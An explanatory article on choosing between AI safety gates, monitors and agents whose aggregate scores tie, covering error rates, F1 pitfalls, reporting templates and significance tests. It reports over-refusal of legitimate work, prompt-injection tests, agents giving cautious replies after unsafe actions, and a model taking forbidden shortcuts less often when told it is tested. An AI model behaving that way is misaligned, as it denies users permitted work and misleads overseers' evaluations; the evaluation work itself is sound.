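# Choosing between AI models that tie on safety scores but make different errors

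## Two kinds of error and the scores that combine them

Many AI systems decide whether something may go ahead. A moderation model reads a post and either flags it or leaves it up. A reviewer model checks a command that a coding agent is about to run and either allows or blocks it. Such a system can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm when it blocks, flags, holds or refuses something acceptable, and it makes a miss when it lets through something it should have stopped. Developers and benchmark authors often combine the two into one safety score, so two models can earn the same score while making quite different errors. Someone choosing between those models can't use the score to decide which one to deploy.

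Near-ties of this kind occur in published results. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had language models decide whether to flag each of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, drawn from seven safety benchmarks. Among the models included for comparison, outside the main ranking, Qwen2.5-32B was right 86.4% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini 85.6%. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% of the benign items and missed 8.7% of the harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% of the benign items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones. The operator of a children's forum would therefore have good reason to choose Qwen2.5-32B, and the operator of a legal research tool would have good reason to choose gpt-5.4-mini. Other models in Hu's results leaned much further toward one kind of error. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign content, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful content.

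### Gates, and agents that refuse by themselves

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, sending email or editing files. When the system under review is an agent, these errors can arise in two places.

A gate is a model or rule, separate from an agent, that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions before they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one in its "auto mode". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs, looking for potentially destructive steps such as the mass deletion of files. By August 2026 Anthropic had made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. A monitor reads content, or the record of an agent's steps, and raises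 an alarm, with or without the power to stop anything.

The other place is the agent itself, which may decline a task or pause to ask before acting, with no gate involved. Anthropic reported an example in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document of test results released with the model. On cyber-related tests in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more requests that it should have accepted, so customers who upgraded got fewer misses and more false alarms.

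An operator can often retrain or replace a gate without changing the agent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained the classifier that screens biology content so that it would trigger on many fewer benign requests. An agent's own refusals, by contrast, come with its coding skill, speed and price. They also affect which tasks reach the gate. If the agent refuses an acceptable task, that task is lost however permissive the gate is, and if it refuses a harmful one, the gate never has to screen it. Error figures for a gate alone therefore do not describe how the gate and the agent perform together.

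Names for the errors vary between these settings. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026), a benchmark of decisions to proceed or hold in workplace tasks, calls a false alarm "over-refusal" and a miss "under-refusal". It counts asking a question, requesting approval and escalating to a person all as holding, so an agent raises a false alarm even if it only stops to check on work that someone had properly authorized. Such a pause usually does less harm than a flat refusal.

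### The four counts

The arithmetic is the same for a gate, a monitor and an agent. A test might have 1,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful (or, for an agent's actions, unauthorized) and 900 are acceptable. Model A misses 10 harmful cases and raises 50 false alarms, while Model B misses 50 and raises 10. A confusion matrix sorts each model's results into four counts, according to whether the case was harmful or acceptable and what the model decided.

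| | A stops | A allows | B stops | B allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful cases | 90 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 900 acceptable cases | 50 | 850 | 10 | 890 |

Most papers label the four cells in terms of detection, so "positive" means harmful. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) follows this convention. Harmful cases that the model stops are true positives (TP), and harmful cases that it allows are false negatives (FN), or misses. Acceptable cases that it stops are false positives (FP), or false alarms, and acceptable cases that it allows are true negatives (TN). All the usual measures are calculated from these four counts.

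| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate (FA) | FP / (FP + TN) | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Miss rate (M) | FN / (FN + TP) | 10% | 50% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 50% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 64% | 83% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 94% | 94% |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.75 | 0.625 |

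The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that the model stops, and the miss rate (M) is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. Together they make up the model's error profile, which is more useful when broken down by type of case. Recall (1 − M) is the share of harmful cases that the model stops. Precision is the share of the cases the model stops that are harmful.

The base rate, π, is the share of cases in actual use that are harmful. It depends on the setting rather than the model. In the example it is 100 / 1,000, or 10%, if the test has the same mix of cases as real use, which is often untrue. Hu's items were about half harmful by design, because a test made up only of harmful items would reward a model that flags everything.

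The error profile loses no information, because FA, M and the two class sizes are enough to reconstruct all four counts. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) point out in *Selecting a classification performance measure* that the number of cases in each class is the same for every model that takes a given test, so only two quantities can vary. A single score reduces those two quantities to one, so many different tables must have the same score.

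Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the model. Hand and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent card transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate, because 1% of the legitimate transactions is about ten times the number of fraudulent ones. The same detector would have higher precision if fraud were more common.

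Most authors use "false positive rate" for FA, the share of acceptable cases stopped, but Hand and colleagues list it as an alternative name for the share of alarms that are false (1 − precision). For model A, FA is 5.6% and the share of alarms that are false is 36%. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from the agent monitors it examined fell on safe runs, so the monitors' precision was between 42% and 61%. Precision alone doesn't show how often a safe run sets off an alarm. Depending on how common unsafe runs are, a monitor with that precision might flag one safe run in five or one in five hundred.

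### What each score counts

Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 are aggregate scores, which combine both kinds of error in one number. Models A and B have the same accuracy but differ on balanced accuracy and F1. A buyer who read only the accuracy column would call them equal, even though A is 18 points ahead on balanced accuracy.

The models tie on accuracy because each makes 60 errors, and accuracy counts a miss the same as a false alarm. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows algebraically that ranking models by accuracy is the same as ranking them by total harm when both errors are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, the paper's example, this would mean that a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release are equally bad. Hand and colleagues contend that equal weights are wrong for most problems. Flores and colleagues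 used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness).

High accuracy is also easy to achieve when harm is rare. In the example, a model that allowed everything would be 90% accurate. Model B is 94% accurate but lets half of the harmful cases through.

A tie on a published benchmark depends partly on the share of harmful cases its designers included. Accuracy equals 1 − [πM + (1 − π)FA], where π is the base rate of harmful cases, M is the miss rate and FA is the false-alarm rate. If each model's error rates stay fixed and only the base rate changes, A scores 94.4% and B 98.4% when 1% of cases are harmful, while A scores 92.2% and B 74.4% when half are. The two models tie only at a base rate of 10%.

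Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two classes, so it does not change with the base rate, but it still weights the two kinds of error unequally. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that it weights each error in inverse proportion to how common its class is. In the example, one extra miss adds 1/100 to the miss rate and one extra false alarm adds 1/900 to the false-alarm rate, so a miss counts as much as nine false alarms. With 10 harmful cases in the thousand, it would count as much as 99. These ratios follow from the composition of the test and need not reflect anyone's judgment of how much worse a miss is. A model with 15 misses and 5 false alarms would tie with A on balanced accuracy, because its 45 fewer false alarms would offset its five extra misses, and its plain accuracy would be 98%.

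F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is harder to interpret. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace it to a 1979 book on information retrieval. The formula omits true negatives, which makes sense for a search engine because the millions of irrelevant documents it correctly leaves out are of no interest. But a gate's true negatives are people's ordinary work going through without interruption, so omitting them makes less sense there.

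A and B both make 60 errors, but A has the higher F1. Ferrer rearranges the formula to show that the shortfall from a perfect score, 1 − F1, equals the number of errors divided by the sum of the harmful cases and the cases the model stops. For A that is 60 / (100 + 140), or 0.25, and for B it is 60 / (100 + 60), or 0.375. When errors are equal, the model that stops more cases gets the better score, whether or not it was right to stop them, which Ferrer calls an odd thing to reward.

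The weight F1 gives a miss relative to a false alarm depends on the performance of the model being assessed. To keep F1 unchanged, each additional miss must be offset by (2 − F1) / F1 fewer false alarms, which is about 1.7 at A's score of 0.75 and 2.2 at B's score of 0.625. Christen and colleagues raise a similar objection about the weights on precision and recall. A model with 40 misses and no false alarms would match A's 0.75.

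Christen and colleagues give an example with 300 positive cases in 1,000. One classifier finds 65% of the positives with a precision of 94%; another finds 93% of them with a precision of 65%. Both have an F1 of 0.769. They conclude that nobody should report F1 without precision and recall. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that screen other models' prompts, reasoning and answers, describes F1 as "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". That is too generous when choosing between two models that lean toward opposite errors, though *TRACE* also measures the two error rates separately.

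The F-beta score makes the weighting adjustable through a parameter, β, which sets the importance of recall relative to precision. F1 is the version with β = 1. With β = 0.5, which favours precision, model B scores higher than model A, 0.74 to 0.68. In *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024), lowering β from 1.5 to 0.5 likewise reversed the order of the paper's own classifiers.

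Each of these scores implies a cost ratio λ, the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. On the 1,000 cases, λ is 1 for accuracy, 9 for balanced accuracy, and, for models in this range, about 2 for F1. None of these values is based on where the model will be used, yet the ratio for a missed insult on a games forum differs from the ratio for a missed command to delete a production database. Ferrer recommends stating the costs openly and comparing models by their expected cost, which is the average cost of their errors per case.

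A deployer choosing between A and B first needs both error rates for each model, by type of case where possible, and a test of whether the difference between the models is larger than chance would produce. The next step is to estimate the base rate and how much worse one kind of error is than the other for the intended use, calculate which model's errors would do less harm there, and check how far off the estimates could be before the answer changes. The deployer can also check whether changing the threshold, the level of suspicion at which a model stops a case, would help more than changing models.

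## What to report in place of a single score

R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides whether each one is safe. Its main measure is F1. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models' results on R-Judge with those of a rule that always answers "unsafe". The rule's F1 was 0.690. Five of the models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

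The rule's score depends only on the base rate of the test. Suppose that a test has N cases and that a share π of them are harmful. A model that stops everything catches all πN harmful cases, misses none and raises (1 − π)N false alarms. With these counts, the formula for F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), becomes:

F1 = 2πN / [2πN + (1 − π)N] = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the formula gives an F1 of 0.690 for flagging every record. The same rule would score 0.18 on a test with 10% harmful cases, 0.67 on one with 50% and 0.95 on one with 90%. An F1 of 0.8 might be impressive on the first of these tests but worse than flagging everything on the last, so readers need the base rate to interpret it.

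Two of the models had nearly the same F1 but made almost opposite errors. OpenAI's o3-mini, with an F1 of 0.702, called only 3% of the safe records unsafe but missed about 45% of the unsafe ones. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B called 96% of the safe records unsafe and missed almost none of the unsafe ones, which works out to an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy separates the two models, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. The "always unsafe" rule gets 0.5.

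Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, found a similar problem in medicine. They tested 15 language models that a hospital could run on its own computers, using four sets of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Most of the notes come in pairs that describe the same case and differ by one sentence, which in one of the notes contains a planted medical mistake, such as the wrong bacterium. They gave each model one note at a time and asked whether it contained a mistake. They ran each model with two prompts and two ways of generating answers.

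The researchers used the pairs to measure each model's both-correct rate, the share of pairs in which it flagged the note with the mistake and cleared the other. A model that flags every note gets one note right in each pair, so its both-correct rate is zero, even though its F1 is 0.67 when half the notes contain mistakes. Labeling each note by coin toss would give a both-correct rate of 25%, and 13 of the 15 models averaged less than that.

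On the largest set of notes, the three models with the highest F1 (Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B) had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. A hospital that chose by F1 would have picked one of them. On three of the four sets, no model ranked in the top three for F1 and also for both-correct rate. Across all the tests, Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the notes with mistakes and 93% of the clean ones.

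The both-correct rate is a useful check but a poor replacement for F1, because it is also a single number. A low value can come from flagging too much or too little. A rate below 25% also doesn't prove that a model is worse than a coin flip. Qwen 3-4B averaged 17%, but it flagged about 84% of the notes with mistakes and 72% of the clean ones, so its flags carried some information. The check also matters less for strong models, as Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge, because a model that judges 90% of each kind of note correctly must get both notes right in at least 80% of the pairs. Where a test has matched pairs, its publisher can report all four outcomes: both right, both flagged, both cleared and both wrong.

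### How many benchmarks measure both errors

Most agent-safety benchmarks measure only one kind of error. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. Another 12 report success on ordinary tasks separately, and three combine safety and task success in a joint score. Only one explicitly tests whether agents refuse legitimate requests. Task success is a weak substitute for a false-alarm rate, because an agent can fail a task through lack of skill as well as excess caution.

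A buyer can't safely infer one error rate from a benchmark that measures only the other. Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, with how often the same models refused harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation across 17 models was −0.01. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but an AgentHarm score can't substitute for a false-alarm rate. AgentHarm also counts failed harmful attempts as safe, which can favour incompetent agents. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that called nearly every R-Judge record unsafe, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed both tests.

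The choice of benchmark can also change the ranking. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the four ranked the models in a similar order. A claim that one agent is "safer" than another therefore needs the name of the test and a description of what it measures.

### A report template

A deployer can ask a vendor for the items below, or run its own test and publish them. The entries use model A's four counts from the earlier example and assume model A is used as a gate for a coding agent. The other details are fictional.

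| Item | Entry for model A |
|---|---|
| System tested | Model version, full prompt and date of test |
| Threshold | Stops an action when its suspicion score is 0.5 or higher |
| Test set | 1,000 proposed actions: 900 from the company's own logs and 100 planted attacks |
| Counts | Harmful: 90 stopped, 10 allowed. Acceptable: 50 stopped, 850 allowed |
| Error rates | Miss rate 10/100 = 10%; false-alarm rate 50/900 = 5.6%; a confidence interval for each |
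| Test base rate | 10% harmful; stopping everything would give an F1 of 0.18 |
| Misses by severity | Severe, such as deleting production data: 4 of 20. Serious, such as exposing a password: 1 of 30. Minor, such as exceeding a small budget: 5 of 50 |
| False alarms by type | Routine actions: 14 of 700. Unusual but authorized actions: 36 of 200 |
| Kinds of stop | 95 blocked outright, 45 held for a person to approve |
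| Unparseable answers | 12 (3 harmful, 9 acceptable), counted as stops because the gate blocks when it gets no clear answer |
| Repeat runs | Five runs: 8 to 13 misses and 46 to 57 false alarms per run; 17 harmful actions allowed at least once |
| Labels | Two engineers labelled every action separately and disagreed on 38; a third engineer decided those |

Model A's overall miss rate is 10%, but it misses 20% of the severe cases. Its false-alarm rate is 2% for routine actions and 18% for unusual but authorized ones, so a team that often does unusual work would find it much more disruptive than they would expect from its average false-alarm rate.

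### Counts and breakdowns

Raw counts let readers recalculate the headline figures. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that inspects an agent's plan before any tool runs. The gate can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision. The paper reports an F1 of 0.949 on a test of 128 plans. According to its appendix, the gate stopped 97 of 103 unsafe plans and allowed 24 of 25 safe ones, which gives an F1 of 0.965 instead. The counts also show that 80% of the test plans were unsafe, so a gate that stopped every plan would have scored 0.892.

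The discrepancy is larger on a harder test of 200 plans, 165 of them unsafe. Hossain and colleagues report a recall of 93.9%, which implies a miss rate of 6%. They also report that NEXUS allowed 21% of the unsafe plans, but their table of counts shows that it allowed 23 of the 165, or 14%. A buyer who saw only one of these figures would have no way to know that the others contradict it.

Breakdowns by type and severity matter because misses often cluster. On the 128-plan test, the results by category imply that all six of NEXUS's misses were among the nine plans in which harm builds up over several steps. All six were also plans that NEXUS should have blocked outright; it made no mistakes on the plans that needed only confirmation or revision. A two-way table of safe and unsafe plans gives a miss rate of 6% but doesn't show either pattern. Nine plans are a small sample, but a deployer whose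 agent does long, multi-step work would want to know about these misses.

The breakdown also pointed to a fix. NEXUS had judged each step with no record of earlier ones. When Hossain and colleagues gave it a memory of those steps, it caught the critical step in all 95 unsafe sessions of a separate test, compared with none without the memory. The researchers wrote those sessions themselves, so the improvement in real use could be smaller.

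A two-way table also counts every response other than "allow" as a catch. If a plan called for a block and NEXUS only asked the user to confirm it, the plan still counted as stopped. NEXUS told safe plans from unsafe ones with 95% accuracy, but it chose the right one of its four responses for only 64% of the plans. Whether that gap matters depends on how carefully users read the requests for confirmation. A report should therefore count blocks and requests for confirmation separately.

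It is worth asking for error rates by language as well as by harm type. In the clinical study, Llama 3.1-70B flagged 78% of the notes in one English set and 41% in a Chinese set from the same benchmark, although half the notes in each set contained a mistake. A hospital in Shanghai could not rely on the error rates measured in English.

### Prompts, thresholds and unclear answers

A model's error rates depend on its prompt and threshold. One of the two prompts in the clinical study told the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. That instruction switched seven of the 15 models from over-flagging (at least 60% of notes flagged) to under-flagging (less than 40%) on at least one set of notes. Zhang and Beheshti found that the more cautious wording mostly replaced one type of error with the other and made the models no better at distinguishing notes with errors from notes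 without them. A buyer who plans to write a new prompt can't assume that the error rates a vendor reports will still hold.

Some answers fit neither column of the confusion matrix, for example because the model rambles, breaks the required format or returns nothing, and the tester has to decide how to count them. Wang and colleagues calculated how much this decision mattered on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data that its tools return. Llama-3.1-8B gave a usable answer in only 116 of 300 cases, and its resistance rate among those was 31.9%. The rate rises to 73.7% if every unusable answer counts as safe and falls to 12.3% if every one counts as a successful attack. Amazon's Nova-Pro gave 275 usable answers, and its rate ranges only from 55.3% to 63.7%. Llama-3.1-8B therefore looks safer than Nova-Pro under the first counting rule and less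 safe under the second.

For a gate, an unclear answer should be counted by what the surrounding software would do with it. If the software blocks the action when it gets no clear answer, an unclear answer on an acceptable action is a false alarm. If it lets the action through, an unclear answer on a harmful action is a miss. In the template, three harmful and nine acceptable actions got unclear answers. With software that let them through, model A would have 13 misses and 41 false alarms.

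### What the graders saw, and how often the test ran

Grading an agent is harder than grading a gate, because an agent's words and actions can differ. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in simulated workplaces. A second model played the user, who was sometimes honest and sometimes trying to get the agent to break a rule. Conversations averaged 14.7 turns. Each run had one of five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal or no conclusive result. The researchers assigned outcomes using both automatic checks of the agent's actions and their effects and judgments by language models, and people reviewed the doubtful cases.

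Asif and colleagues then tried grading with less evidence and counted how many of the final labels they failed to recover.

| Evidence used | Unsafe completions lost | Over-refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply only | 22% | 18% |
| Language-model judge only | 11% | 9% |
| Automatic checks only | 7% | 14% |
| Judge and automatic checks | 3% | 4% |

An agent may write a cautious final reply after it has shared a restricted file, so a grader who reads only the reply will record a refusal. Automatic checks detect that the file was shared, but they are worse at judging whether a refusal was justified, which takes some understanding of the context. These percentages measure agreement with the benchmark's final labels, so they don't account for any mistakes in those labels.

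*BLINDSPOT* also reports that Llama-3.3-70B completed 97% of the harmless tasks and wrongly refused 10% of them. It defines both figures as shares of the same runs, and a run can have only one outcome, so the figures can't both be right. Published counts would let readers trace the mistake.

Test length also affects the results. In Asif and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe completions was 5% when the conversation stopped after one turn and 22% when it ran to its full length. The rate also rose when the simulated user could adapt to the agent's replies. A buyer whose agents will work for hours should ask how long the test sessions were and whether the attacker could change tactics.

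A single run can also understate the risk, because a model may behave differently each time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the fewest unsafe completions, failed in 3% of test set-ups when each ran once, and failed at least once in 11% when each ran ten times. GPT-4o's figures were 23% and 51%. The template has room for both the ten-run figure, which matters most where an attacker can keep trying, and the average per run, which matters more for ordinary mistakes by honest users.

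All of these counts depend on the labels, because a correct decision counts as an error if its label is wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates the tools that an agent uses. Human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures it found as real-world risks. A report should include who set the labels, how often they disagreed and how they settled the disagreements. It should also disclose whether a gate's designers wrote its test cases. Hossain and colleagues disclose this and advise treating their results on such cases as upper bounds.

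### Rules and standards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a short standard document to accompany each released model, stating its intended uses, decision thresholds and performance for different groups of people. The paper's worked example, a smile detector, reported false positive and false negative rates by age and gender. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a voluntary technical specification from 2022, sets out methods for measuring how well a model classifies, including the confusion matrix.

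The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which accuracy measures they used. The Act does not prescribe a particular measure, so a buyer may still have to ask for both error rates. Many moderation filters and gates for coding agents would fall outside the high-risk category. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so buyers should check which date applies to their system.

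### Whether buyers need one number

Many buyers will object that they can't use a page of figures. A company comparing ten products has to rank them, and its procurement rules may require a single score. A long report also gives a vendor more chances to advertise whichever row looks best. These objections are fair, and a buyer does have to make one decision from all the figures.

The vendor can't do this for the buyer without knowing the buyer's base rate and cost ratio. A vendor's composite score, like F1, has some other weighting built in. *BLINDSPOT* includes one, the geometric mean of the share of harmless tasks completed and the share of attacks that did not end in an unsafe completion. GPT-4.5 scores slightly higher on it than Claude Opus 4.6, 85.5 against 83.1, because it completed 86% of the harmless tasks, against 72%. But 15% of the attacks on GPT-4.5 ended in an unsafe completion,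 against 4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A single score is harmless when one model is better on both errors. GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer unsafe completions than GPT-4.5 (2% against 15%) and fewer over-refusals (7% against 13%), so any sensible weighting would put it first. In other cases, the buyer can calculate its own score from the two error rates, its base rate, and how much worse it considers one error than the other. To prevent vendors from picking the weighting that most favors their model, the buyer can fix the formula before seeing any results and ask every vendor for the same four counts.

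## Testing whether the difference is real

The four counts in a vendor's report come from the vendor's cases. A buyer comparing two such reports can't tell how much of the gap between the models is due to chance, or whether either test resembled the buyer's own traffic. A trial on the buyer's own cases helps with both problems. For a gate or a monitor, the trial takes little work apart from labelling, because both models can classify the same logged actions without stopping any of them.

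### How to run the trial

1. Collect cases from the setting where the model will work. Take a random sample of proposed actions, including those that the current safeguard blocked. Harmful actions are usually too rare in such a sample to give a useful miss rate, so add a separate set of planted attacks and report the two sets separately.
2. Run both candidates on every case with the prompt and threshold intended for deployment, and record their verdicts without acting on them. The existing safeguard stays in charge. If one candidate were in charge, its blocks would change what the agent did next, and the other candidate would be judging cases that its rival had shaped.
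3. Have people label the cases without seeing either verdict, and have a second person check the difficult ones. Some labels will remain open to dispute, as some are in SteerBench-Work.
4. Compare the models' misses on the harmful cases and, separately, their false alarms on the acceptable ones.
5. Repeat the trial after every update to the model, its prompt or its safeguards.

A gate can be tested on logs, but comparing two agents' refusals requires running them. The tester gives both agents the same real tasks in a copy of the working environment, where nothing they do affects the outside world. The tasks should look like ordinary work, because a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a 2026 blog post by peralice, describes a small experiment on this, which peralice calls "very tentative". Anthropic's Claude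 Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Adding the line therefore doubled the gap between the two versions, from 23 points to 46.

Updates can change how often a model makes either error without any action by the customer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, that model's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than Claude Opus 5's. A customer who rejected Fable 5 for blocking too much would need to test again.

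### How far off a measured rate can be

Model A in the running example missed 10 of 100 harmful cases. Another 100 cases from the same source might have produced 6 misses, or 15. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. The simplest textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], works badly when errors are rare. If a model makes no errors in the test, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero.

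The Wilson interval behaves better. For an error rate p measured on n cases, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| | Count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, misses | 10 of 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| Model B, misses | 50 of 100 | 50% | 40.4% to 59.6% |
| Model A, false alarms | 50 of 900 | 5.6% | 4.2% to 7.2% |
| Model B, false alarms | 10 of 900 | 1.1% | 0.6% to 2.0% |
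| Model A, severe misses | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8.1% to 41.6% |

The intervals for A and B are far apart on both errors, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The last row is much less certain because it includes only 20 severe cases, and the true figure could be as low as 8% or as high as 40%. A buyer worried about severe harm would want more of those cases before drawing any conclusion from the breakdown.

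When a model misses no harmful cases in a test, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its true miss rate. If that rate is M, the chance that the model catches all n independent harmful cases is (1 − M)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when M is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit. A model that catches all 50 harmful cases in a test could still miss about 6% of harmful cases in use. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 harmful cases with no misses, or about 470 with one. NEXUS with its memory caught all 95 unsafe sessions, but that result is still compatible with a miss rate of 3%.

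Three hundred real harmful cases can be hard to find. If one action in 400 is harmful, a tester would have to label about 120,000 actions to collect them, which is why most trials rely on planted attacks. The calculation is valid only if the attacks differ from one another. Fifty rewordings of one trick are closer to one case than to fifty, because a model that catches the first will probably catch the rest.

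### Counting the disagreements

Comparing two separate intervals wastes information when both models judged the same cases. Some cases are easy and both models get them right; others fool both. Suppose that a third candidate, model C, misses 18 of the 100 harmful cases on which A missed 10. The results might overlap like this:

| | C stops | C allows |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 80 | 10 |
| A allows | 2 | 8 |

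The models disagree on 12 cases, and C made the mistake on ten of them and A on two. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only those 12. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which also uses the test, notes that cases where the models agree, like the other 88 here, carry no information about a difference between them.

The exact form of the test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If A and C were equally likely to be the one at fault, a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 2, in either direction, would occur in 3.9% of tests. This percentage is the p-value, and a p-value below 5% conventionally counts as evidence of a real difference. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the exact form to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1.

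With more disagreements, an approximation is good enough. It divides (|b − c| − 1)² by (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of disagreements on each side of the split, and compares the result with 3.84. Here it gives 49/12, or 4.08, which leads to the same conclusion. A free Python library, *evalci* (2026), uses the exact test below 25 disagreements and the approximation at 25 or more. It also returns an interval for the size of the difference.

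The p-value depends on how many cases both models missed, as well as on their totals. If A and C had missed only four of the same cases, they would have disagreed on 20, with C wrong on 14 of those and A wrong on 6. C's total would still be 18 and A's 10, but the p-value would be 11.5%. A buyer who has only each vendor's totals can't tell how many errors the models share, so it is worth asking for case-by-case results.

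*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a formula for the interval around a paired difference. The difference is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is √[(b + c) − (c − b)²/n] / n. With the 10-to-2 split, C's miss rate is 8 points higher than A's, with an interval from 1.4 to 14.6 points. With the 14-to-6 split, the interval runs from −0.6 to 16.6. In the paper's comparisons, pairing shrank the standard errors to between 18% and 91% of what separate samples would have given. This reduction takes no extra work if the tester runs both models on the same cases.

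Misses and false alarms need separate tests. Models A and B each made 60 errors on the 1,000 cases, so however many errors they shared, the cases that only one model got wrong would split evenly between them. A single McNemar test on all 1,000 cases would therefore give a p-value of 1. On the 100 harmful cases alone, B missed 40 more than A, and the p-value is below one in a million even with the overlap in errors that gives the weakest evidence of a difference. Pooling the cases would make the misleading tie in accuracy look like a statistical finding.

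A tester who also compares the models on every category of harm may find some differences by luck. With 12 categories and two identical models, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 5% can approach one half. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring the smallest p-value to fall below 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which tests models on flawed problems and their valid twins, applied Holm's correction across 40 tests.

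That study also ran some of its problems twice. On one group of 18 flawed problems, Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict both times on only 11, even though its total rejections were similar, at nine in the first run and eight in the second. Four rejections became acceptances, and three acceptances became rejections. Gates that approve coding agents' actions can also change their verdicts between runs, so a tester should run each candidate more than once on the same cases to measure how much it disagrees with itself.

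### When the test finds no difference

A p-value above 5% means the test failed to rule out luck, and a small test will often fail to do so even when the models really differ. In the 20-disagreement version of the A and C example, the data fit both a gap of zero and a gap of 16 points, so it would be a mistake to call the result a tie. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash was 14.3 points less accurate than GPT-4o-mini on German questions with incomplete background information, yet McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.39. In some other conditions, the two models disagreed on fewer than five questions, which was too few to test.

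To show that two models are close enough to treat as equal, the tester must decide beforehand how large a gap would matter (the margin), then show that the true gap is smaller. The usual method, called TOST (two one-sided tests), amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used TOST to compare six models with and without scaffolds, with a margin of 2 percentage points fixed in advance. Scaffolds are software that breaks up a model's task or feeds its answers back to it.

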